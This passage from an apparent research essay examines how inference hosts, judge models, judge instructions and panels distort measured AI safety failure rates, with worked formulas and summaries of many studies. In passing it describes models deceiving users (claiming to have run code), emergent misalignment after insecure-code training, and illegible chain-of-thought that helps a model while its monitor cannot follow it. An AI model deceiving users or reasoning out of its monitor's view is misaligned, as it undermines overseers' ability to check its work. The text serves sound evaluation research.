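Neither study used Jose's judge and questions, so the rerun is still the closest comparison. Most disagreements between studies are much harder to attribute to a provider. In *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, R1, accessed through OpenRouter, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. A change in the version of R1 on OpenRouter is one possible reason, but the newer study also used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

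### Jose's reply

In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" evidence that bad inference setups had contaminated his results. He accepted that the paper therefore lacks good evidence for some of its claims, and thought in hindsight that a subset of the results would have made "a mildly interesting blogpost". He also wrote that he should have compared providers with capability tests instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

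Jose also mentioned separate feedback that the judge had inflated some scores by marking reasoning as illegible when it was readable but hard to follow. He considered this a smaller problem than the provider. This inflation would probably have raised Novita's scores too, so it can't explain the gap between the hosts. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports that illegible reasoning is difficult to reproduce in open models and that using a language model to detect it has limitations.

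Jose still defended two parts of the paper. He thought the results for QwQ, a Qwen model, were less sensitive to the provider, though he wasn't confident. The rerun covered only R1, so it didn't test the QwQ results. Roytburg and colleagues ran QwQ on their own machines and ranked its reasoning fourth for helping weaker models, which suggests that much of it was readable in that setup.

Jose also maintained that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. The blogger had argued that the gibberish wasn't helping R1 answer correctly, since Targon did worse where its text was least readable. Jose replied that unreadable reasoning could be less useful than readable reasoning but still better than none. That would be a problem for monitoring, because a model could benefit from text that its monitor can't follow. He pointed to an experiment with 100 samples for each of 100 questions. Legibility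 correlated very little with accuracy overall, but on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility.

The blogger agreed with this distinction and had claimed only that R1 would do better with legible reasoning. The blogger also suspected that R1 would do roughly as well if it stopped when the gibberish began, but hadn't tested this.

Jose's truncation experiment bears on that second claim, but its 53% drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Cutting a chain of thought at the first unreadable passage also removes any readable steps that follow, and losing those could lower accuracy even if the gibberish did nothing. If any transcripts came from a faulty host, their results would also reflect how the model responds to damage to its own text, not how it learned to reason in training.

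### Why three samples gave no protection

All three samples for each question came from Targon, so they could not have shown that another host would give a different result. Even 300 samples per question would have centred on Targon's average of about 4.3.

Repeating the whole experiment didn't reveal the problem either. Jose's repository has another R1 run from about an hour later, with similar results. A third run, from two days earlier, used every GPQA-Diamond question once but didn't record which providers answered. The configuration allowed two providers, but the router used only one. If it had split the requests between Targon and a sound host, the difference might have shown up in the logs.

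A check on a second provider would have been cheap, because Jose already had the code. Roytburg and colleagues found that R1 and two similar models averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 reasoning tokens per problem. At 4,800 tokens each, 300 outputs would total about 1.4 million tokens and cost about $7 at an assumed price of $5 per million, plus the cost of having GPT-4o read them. Questions without answer choices may need longer reasoning, but three times as many tokens would still cost only about $22.

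A much smaller check would probably have been enough. On Targon, 34.9% of outputs scored 5 or more. Suppose a second host had the same rate and was given 20 randomly chosen questions, with one output for each. The chance that all 20 outputs would score below 5 is 0.651²⁰, or about one in 5,000. That result would therefore have shown that the two hosts differed, and the check would have cost roughly 50 cents at the assumed price.

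The capability test that Jose suggested in his reply would have needed more outputs. Reliably detecting a rise in correct answers from 36.6% to 40.5% could take about 2,400 outputs per host, while detecting the fall in incorrect answers could take about 270. Comparing legibility on a few questions first, and running the larger accuracy test only if the hosts disagreed, would have required the fewest outputs.

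## How do a judge's errors change the reported failure rate?

Moving Jose's experiment to another host changed its result, but the judge had also wrongly marked some readable reasoning as illegible. Judges that check answers for harm make similar mistakes, passing some harmful answers and flagging some harmless ones. An evaluator who knows how often each mistake happens can calculate the effect on the failure rate.

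A judge's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless. Human labelers decide which outputs count as harmful, and most of this research treats their labels as correct.

Let θ be the true failure rate. The judge correctly flags a share of the harmful outputs equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share of the harmless ones equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

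reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, so the true rate is 10%. The table shows what two judges would report from the same transcripts. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Harmful outputs flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 60 |
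| Harmless outputs flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Precision | 51% | 87% |
| Reported failure rate | 18.5% | 6.9% |

Repetition doesn't correct either figure. With 10,000 outputs, the strict judge's reported failure rate would vary little around the wrong value, falling between 17.7% and 19.3% in about 95% of runs.

When failures are rare, specificity matters most. If a model never failed, the strict judge would still report a failure rate of 10% and the lenient one 1%. A very low reported rate is therefore evidence of high specificity. Any judge that does better than guessing reports a failure rate of at least 1 − specificity on average, so Anthropic's 0.47% for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai implies that its grading wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of the harmless outputs. That figure doesn't limit how many failures the grading missed. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms, the true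 rate would be 0.94%.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%, for the strict judge and 0.059 / 0.59, also 10%, for the lenient judge. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic estimator for this problem.

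Evaluators don't know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance. They estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people and the judge have both labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error of the corrected rate:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

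Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of test outputs, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. With 1,000 test outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for the strict judge and 2.2 for the lenient one. The lenient judge misses 40% of harmful outputs, but its estimate is more precise because it rarely flags harmless ones.

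Even an unlimited number of test outputs would lower the strict judge's standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the human labels unevenly between harmless and harmful outputs. For the strict judge, their rule gives about six harmless outputs for each harmful one, which would lower the standard error to 2.9 points with the same 200 labels.

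Having people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, without using a judge, would do better still, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a calibrated judge is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of test outputs is unlimited, both must exceed about 0.93 when the true rate is 10%, and about 0.99 when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Few judges are likely to be accurate enough when failures are rare.

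### How large the errors are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench. Three people had labeled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained to label harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to answer yes or no. Gao reports each judge's sensitivity and precision, and the other two columns in the table were calculated from these.

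| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 3% |

The same outputs could therefore produce a harmful rate from 3% to 53%. The HarmBench classifier may have had an advantage, because its developers built this set of outputs to validate it. The best current judges probably have higher sensitivities, since the general models had at most about seven billion parameters and Gao didn't tune their instructions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a larger model, GPT-4o, agreed with a human on 86.0% of 400 outputs.

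Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44%, which is close to the human figure because the classifier misses so little harm. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result is still about 8%, because the multiplication removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed failures.

Precision also depends on the failure rate. If 5% of the outputs were harmful, the same classifier would flag about 20% of them all as harmful, and its precision would be 0.24. An evaluator who multiplied that 20% by the old precision of 0.835 would estimate a failure rate of 17%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity would give 5%, provided that neither had changed.

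### Error rates borrowed from another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to calibrate a judge on one model's outputs and apply the correction to other models. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models have different failure rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, uses error rates from 164 human-labeled pairs of items to correct a model's labels on 65,704 pairs, and explicitly assumes that these rates are constant.

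Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results when they aren't constant:

bias = [θ · ΔSe − (1 − θ) · ΔSp] / J

ΔSe and ΔSp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the tested model, each minus its borrowed value. J is the borrowed sensitivity plus the borrowed specificity, minus 1.

Suppose an evaluator calibrates the strict judge on one model and then tests another, whose safe answers discuss dangers in more detail. The judge's specificity drops from 0.90 to 0.80 on these answers. If the true failure rate is 10%, the reported rate is 27.5%. Correcting it with the values measured on the first model gives 20.6%, about twice the true rate.

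Fiedler found a much larger error on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The judge, Mistral Large, decided whether a model's reasoning led to the correct answer. Its sensitivity, here the share of correct answers it recognised, was 0.99 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.75 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, and the judge's uncorrected figure was 70%. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers gave 24%.

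Calibrating on Gemma's own answers didn't solve the problem, because the judge could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones (J was 0.09). Dividing by such a small number gave a confidence interval from 0% to 100%. Fiedler got better results with a form of prediction-powered inference. This method starts from human labels on the tested model's own outputs and uses the judge's labels only to refine the estimate, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimate for Gemma was 81%, with an interval from 72% to 89%.

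A judge's error rates can differ between models just because the models write differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, in three other styles. A human who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. In one style, however, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful outputs, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. For a model with a true failure rate of 10%, this change in style would lower the reported rate from 28.6% to 19.0%. These figures are rough because each error rate comes from only 50 outputs. Another judge, Llama Guard 3, missed no more harmful outputs in that style than in the original.

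### Judges on unfamiliar outputs

Attacks on a model's safety training can produce text unlike the outputs on which developers usually validate judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on such text. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with several attack methods, and had people rate the outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

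The judges did little better than chance on a sample of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The average accuracy across all the judges is 57% in the paper's text but 53% in a figure caption.

The main limit of this study is that people labeled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The study provides little evidence about missed harm, because nobody checked the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. The selection also excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the comparison with a coin flip applies only to the difficult cases. If 95% of all outputs were refusals that a judge labeled correctly, and it labeled 55% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 98%.

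The paper's sample counts are also inconsistent. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It reports the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total, but they are 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper notes that higher harm ratings were less common. If so, nearly four out of five outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms.

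False alarms inflate the success rate especially when researchers count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of many outputs. If the judge has a specificity of 0.99 and its false alarms are independent, it has a 10% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless outputs and a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100. One of the attack methods in the study generated up to 10,000 outputs per request.

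### When only the judges are compared

Evaluators without enough human labels often compare judges with one another. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies flagged 21 and 19 of the same 250 outputs as unsafe. The totals were almost equal, but only 14 outputs were flagged by both judges, and 12 were flagged by just one. The judges agreed on 95.2% of all outputs, but a judge that marked every output safe would have agreed with either of them more than 90% of the time.

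Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share the same errors. For several requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. The other study had a better check, since a human also labeled 185 of its outputs and largely agreed with the main judge.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between judges in Garak, a program that sends attack prompts to a model and scores the replies. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for keywords. The researchers used these judges and a language model, Grok-4.1, to score the same roughly 23,000 replies from three models. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

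A third judge, GPT-5.2, served as the reference. Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89% of the outputs in the 22 categories, compared with 72% for the built-in judges. In one category, the built-in judge agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, so reversing every label would have produced 98% agreement. The built-in judge probably defines a successful attack differently, since random mistakes can't explain such consistent disagreement.

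Erez and colleagues report that a model's measured vulnerability can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. This figure is an upper bound, not a shift they observed. They calculated it for each category by subtracting Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 from 100%. If two judges agree on 67% of the outputs, their failure rates can differ by at most 33 points, and they differ by that much only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. The paper's detailed results include a category with 59.5% agreement, for which the same method would give about 40 points.

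The actual shift can be much smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When the researchers compared GPT-5.2's judgments with human labels on 200 outputs, it was wrong on 14, so its reported rate could have been off by up to 7 points in either direction. But it marked ten failed attacks as successful and missed four successful ones, so the rate was only 3 points too high.

### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

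In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model the same and changed only its instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers at temperature zero with 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge assessed each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether it was told to act as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

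| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Small changes in wording caused most of the variation. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 31.8% with the system prompt "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric" and 20.3% with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation".

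DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of models with similar rates varied. GLM-5's rate was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's with one set (7.9% against 5.8%) and lower with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, and in 84% of the samples the order of these two models depended on the instructions.

Requests for copyrighted text, which also produced many of the unstable labels in Larsen's study, probably explain most of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. They made up a quarter of the requests, so that difference moves the overall rate by about ten points. A test without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to the wording of the instructions.

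Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions gave the most accurate rates. An appendix gives GLM-5 a range of only 6.4 points, which conflicts with the rates in the main results.

Changing the wording of a judge's instructions can change its sensitivity and specificity, so an evaluator who edits them after calibration needs to calibrate again. The edit may also not have the intended effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own.

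### Judging the same transcript again

A judge can also give different labels to the same transcript under the same instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. For half the questions the figure was no more than about 5%, but for one it reached 56%. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

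These results probably overstate the problem for safety tests. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and the order of the two answers varied between repeats, which may have changed some verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found substantial inconsistency when judges compared answers. The most consistent judge on the MT-Bench benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

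Averages are much steadier than individual labels. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o-mini judge 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not models ranked next to each other.

Judging every transcript many times and averaging the labels removes this random error but leaves the bias, so the lenient judge's average would settle at 6.9%, not 10%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

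A majority vote can change the bias, depending on why the judge misses failures. If the lenient judge has a 60% chance of flagging any given harmful output on each verdict, the majority of 11 verdicts will flag about 75% of the harmful outputs. If the judge always flags the same 60% and misses the rest, the majority will also flag 60%. An evaluator who uses majority votes has to measure the sensitivity and specificity of the vote, because those of a single verdict may not apply.

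## Does changing the judge change which model looks worse?

A judge that reports the wrong failure rates can still put two models in the right order. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the formula for the reported rate gives

reported gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any judge that does better than guessing, the factor in brackets is positive, so the gap shrinks but the same model still looks worse. Suppose model X fails on 10% of prompts and model Y on 8%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 on both. The measured failure rates would be 9.9% for X and 8.1% for Y.

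If the judge's specificity on Y is only 0.94, it reports a rate of 12.7% for Y, and Y now looks worse than X. The order reverses once specificity on Y drops below about 0.97. A difference in sensitivity matters less when failures are rare, because sensitivity affects only how harmful outputs are judged. Sensitivity on X would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.72 to reverse the order.

Two judges can disagree much more about one model than about another. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the same 3,534 responses from medical tests. The share GPT-5.4-nano labeled unsafe was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less than 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. The paper concludes that GPT-5.4-nano labels too many responses unsafe, and does so more for some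 models than others. The pattern could also arise if Sonnet missed many unsafe responses and Gemini had more of them.

### Three judges, three rankings

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for deception in conversation, such as claiming to have run code when they had not. Grok 4.3 played the user in 120 six-turn conversations with each model. A judge then checked each transcript against ten criteria, and a transcript failed if it broke any of them. All three models also judged the same 360 transcripts. The table gives failure rates, calculated from the pass rates in the paper.

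| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

Each judge produces a different ranking, and GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last depending on the judge. As a judge, Grok 4.3 failed only 11 transcripts in total, so the order in its column could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is 18 points under the GPT-5.5 judge and 17 points in the opposite direction under the Opus judge. Each gap is more than three standard errors, so chance can't explain the reversal.

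To measure how much the failure rate varies when no setting changes, the researchers generated the GPT-5.5 conversations three more times and had the same judge label them. The rate ranged from 13% to 18%, which they treated as their noise floor. When the judge labeled the original transcripts five more times, the rate stayed between 17% and 19%. Repeating the evaluation with one judge would therefore not have revealed that another judge would reverse the models' order.

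On GPT-5.5's own conversations, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges gave failure rates only two points apart, but they labelled 26 of the 120 conversations differently. Opus more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pressing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. When both failed a transcript, they mostly cited the same criteria, so they disagreed mainly about which transcripts were bad enough to fail. Changing only the amount of evidence that the GPT-5.5 judge needed lowered the failure rate from about 20% to less than 10%.

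The scoring rule can also make specificity differ between models. Suppose each criterion has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. A harmless transcript then fails with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ, where k is the number of criteria that apply. That is 11% for six criteria and 18% for ten. The judge skips criteria that a conversation doesn't test, so a model that makes more claims about its own actions, for example, could be judged on more criteria and get more false alarms.

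### Repeating a comparison with another company's judge

Evaluators without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim (2026) tested this check in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study whose hypotheses and analysis they fixed before collecting the main results. Five judges compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering nine models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

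The table compares the judges with the human votes. The last two columns cover the 23 pairs of models for which the votes showed a statistically significant preference.

| Judge | Model pairs ranked differently from people (of 36) | Significant conclusions that matched people | Pairs not settled by 100 verdicts (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
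| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |

Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would stay stable, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings match and falls as they order more pairs differently.

Their replication test used the three cheapest judges: Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. When two judges agreed, their conclusion matched the human votes 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a single judge. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna agreed with them on only eight pairs, and seven of those shared conclusions were correct.

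More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help either. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and up to 100 verdicts for each pair of models. They counted a pair as settled when at least 95% of the samples favored the model that people preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts each, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. The other judges failed to settle many pairs because their preferences were nearly even or favored the other model. If people prefer model A's answers 60% of the time but a judge prefers them only 48% of the time, a sample of 100 verdicts will favor A about one time in three, and a sample of 1,000 only about one in ten.

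The two larger judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with people less often than Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Arena votes record what users liked, and each comparison had only one vote, so lower agreement doesn't show that the larger models judged worse. They might give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but Han and Kim didn't test this. Luna may also have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

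Han and Kim registered a plan with six judges but dropped the sixth, an open-weight model, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say they didn't open the extra hosting account it needed. Dropping it can't have decided the result on rankings, because even a sixth judge that agreed perfectly with people would have raised the median τ only to 0.78. But the omission could have changed the replication result, which depends heavily on one judge. At the same stage, they changed the rule for counting majority votes, which none of their hypotheses used.

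### Rankings that survived a change of judge

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, ranked eight models in the same order. The study measured emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers trained each model on 13 datasets and scored the increase in eight kinds of bad behavior. Average scores ranged from about 0 to 0.57 across the models, and the two judges never differed by more than 0.03 on the same model.

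Four models in the middle of the ranking had scores between 0.20 and 0.24. The Llama judge's scores for two of them differed by only 0.001, so the identical order was partly luck. When the researchers varied the cutoffs that turn a judge's ratings into labels, only these four models changed places.

The way they calculated the scores also removes some judge error. If r is a model's failure rate before the training and r′ the rate after it, the score for one behavior is

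(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If the judge misses no failures and has the same specificity before and after training, r′ − r and 1 − r both equal their true values multiplied by that specificity, which cancels when one is divided by the other. A judge that is biased against one model's style would therefore distort this ratio less than it would a direct comparison of failure rates.

Domingues and colleagues chose the two judges by comparing eight candidates with one person's labels on 425 responses, and they didn't use any tested model as a judge. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 between the judges but about 0.60 between each judge and the person. The human-labeled set included extra difficult cases, which explains part of the difference. But the judges may also share errors, so they could agree on a wrong ranking of the models.

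Scores on a public index also changed little with new judges. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the judges on three of its tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with people. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, the largest increase was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. The comparison is imperfect because the update also changed another benchmark, and the index averages several tests, which dilutes the effect of any one judge.

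Two judges can also agree on the direction of an effect but not on its size. The medical study tested a prompt about whether the available evidence was sufficient. On the same 1,200 pairs of responses, the prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 24.7 points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and 13.1 points with Sonnet.

Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) provides a weaker example. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini score 100 outputs from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). About half came from models trained on insecure code and the rest from models trained on secure code. The insecure group scored 1.04 points higher with Haiku and 0.54 higher with GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges therefore rated the insecure group as more aligned, the opposite of the paper's main finding that insecure code can make some large models less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein explain that the sample wasn't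 expected to show this effect because it mixes models with and without it. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.7, so the matching directions could be a coincidence. They did not repeat the comparison for each model with a second judge.

### What makes an order stable

For the ranking to stay the same under a different judge, the gap between models has to be large compared with the effect of changing the judge. Domingues and colleagues' judges differed by at most 0.03 on a scale where the models were up to 0.57 apart. In ASSERT, changing the judge moved Grok 4.3's failure rate by 47 points, while no judge put the best and worst models more than 32 points apart. An 18-point gap there, which would look decisive with one judge, therefore gave little assurance that another judge would rank the models the same way.

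Judges also agree more when the criterion requires less interpretation. Domingues and colleagues' two judges had a κ above 0.88 on both abusive and dangerous content but only 0.61 on sycophancy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges gave similar ratings for violence but not for advice in regulated fields. One judge, Haiku, marked most responses in those fields unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

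Writing down the criteria doesn't guarantee that judges will agree. The ASSERT judges disagreed despite having the same ten criteria, and Alloula and colleagues found that judges seldom adopt a definition of safety that differs from their own. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording a safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items, depending on the judge. The judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items, so the same wording could favor model X with one judge and model Y with another.

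The choice of judge can change how models rank even when the models and the criterion stay the same. Han and Kim gave five judges the same instructions and answers, but the number of model pairs each judge ranked differently from people ranged from 2 to 15. A small set of human labels would have shown that Luna was unreliable before the main comparison. The set has to include outputs from every model in the comparison, because a judge can be accurate on one model and poor on another, as Fiedler's biology test showed.

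### Do judges favor their own models?

A judge that favors its own outputs would make different errors on different models. The ASSERT results partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each gave themselves the lowest failure rate, but Grok 4.3 gave the lowest rate to Opus.

Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge favored a provider's models than people did. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favored their own providers' models 13 to 19 points more than other providers' models. Haiku leaned 14 points against its own provider's models. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models, but it favored Anthropic's 25 points more than people did, a stronger preference than any judge showed for its own provider's models. Excluding judges from the same company as a tested model would therefore not have removed the bias.

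Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges may choose their own answers to questions they can't solve. A judge comparing its own wrong answer to a mathematics problem with another model's correct one may repeat its original mistake and prefer the wrong answer, regardless of which model wrote it. Using a judge that could solve the problem would then help, but hiding which model wrote each answer wouldn't.

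### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, which removes errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only two. Kohli (2026), whose work Han and Kim summarise, found strongly correlated errors in panels that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better.

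Han and Kim found similar overlap. Their three cheapest judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, but would have done so on only 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Some of this overlap must come from the votes, because good judges will all disagree with a user who has unusual taste. Still, the majority vote of all five judges ranked four pairs of models differently from people, while Haiku and Flash-Lite alone each ranked two differently. Domingues and colleagues' panel also agreed with the human labels no better than its stronger member did, with a κ of 0.73 compared with 0.74.

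In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges, all now several generations old, on pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. They added superficial features to the answers, such as an opening apology that left the harmful text in place. When every answer from one model began with the apology, that model's win rate rose by as much as 15 points. An evaluator could therefore mistake a more apologetic model for a safer one. Choosing judges with opposite biases can make a panel more useful.

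The most reliable of their three panels contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Llama tended to favor the first answer and Sonnet the second, so their biases partly cancelled. All three favored answers containing apologies, though Command R Plus did so only slightly. The panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, and it agreed with people about as well as the best single judge. But apologies and the order of the answers still influenced its verdicts.

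A majority vote among judges cannot correct an error that most of them share. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses written as acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. Many of their other failures were specific to one judge, so a majority vote could correct some of those. It would probably still pass most of the unsafe acrostics, and any of the seven judges would make a model that often wrote them look safer than it was.

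## How can an evaluation separate these causes, and what should it report?

Suppose an evaluator measures a failure rate of 10% with one host, one temperature and one judge. If the effects of these choices simply add up, then

reported rate = m + h + t + j + e

Here m is the model's average failure rate over all the hosts, temperatures and judges of interest. The terms h, t and j are the shifts caused by this particular host, temperature and judge, and e is random error. Repeating the run shrinks e but leaves the other four terms unchanged. A model with an average of 10% and no shifts would give the same data as one with an average of 6%, a host that adds one point and a judge that adds three. No statistical method can distinguish these cases, because every output has the same host and the same judge.

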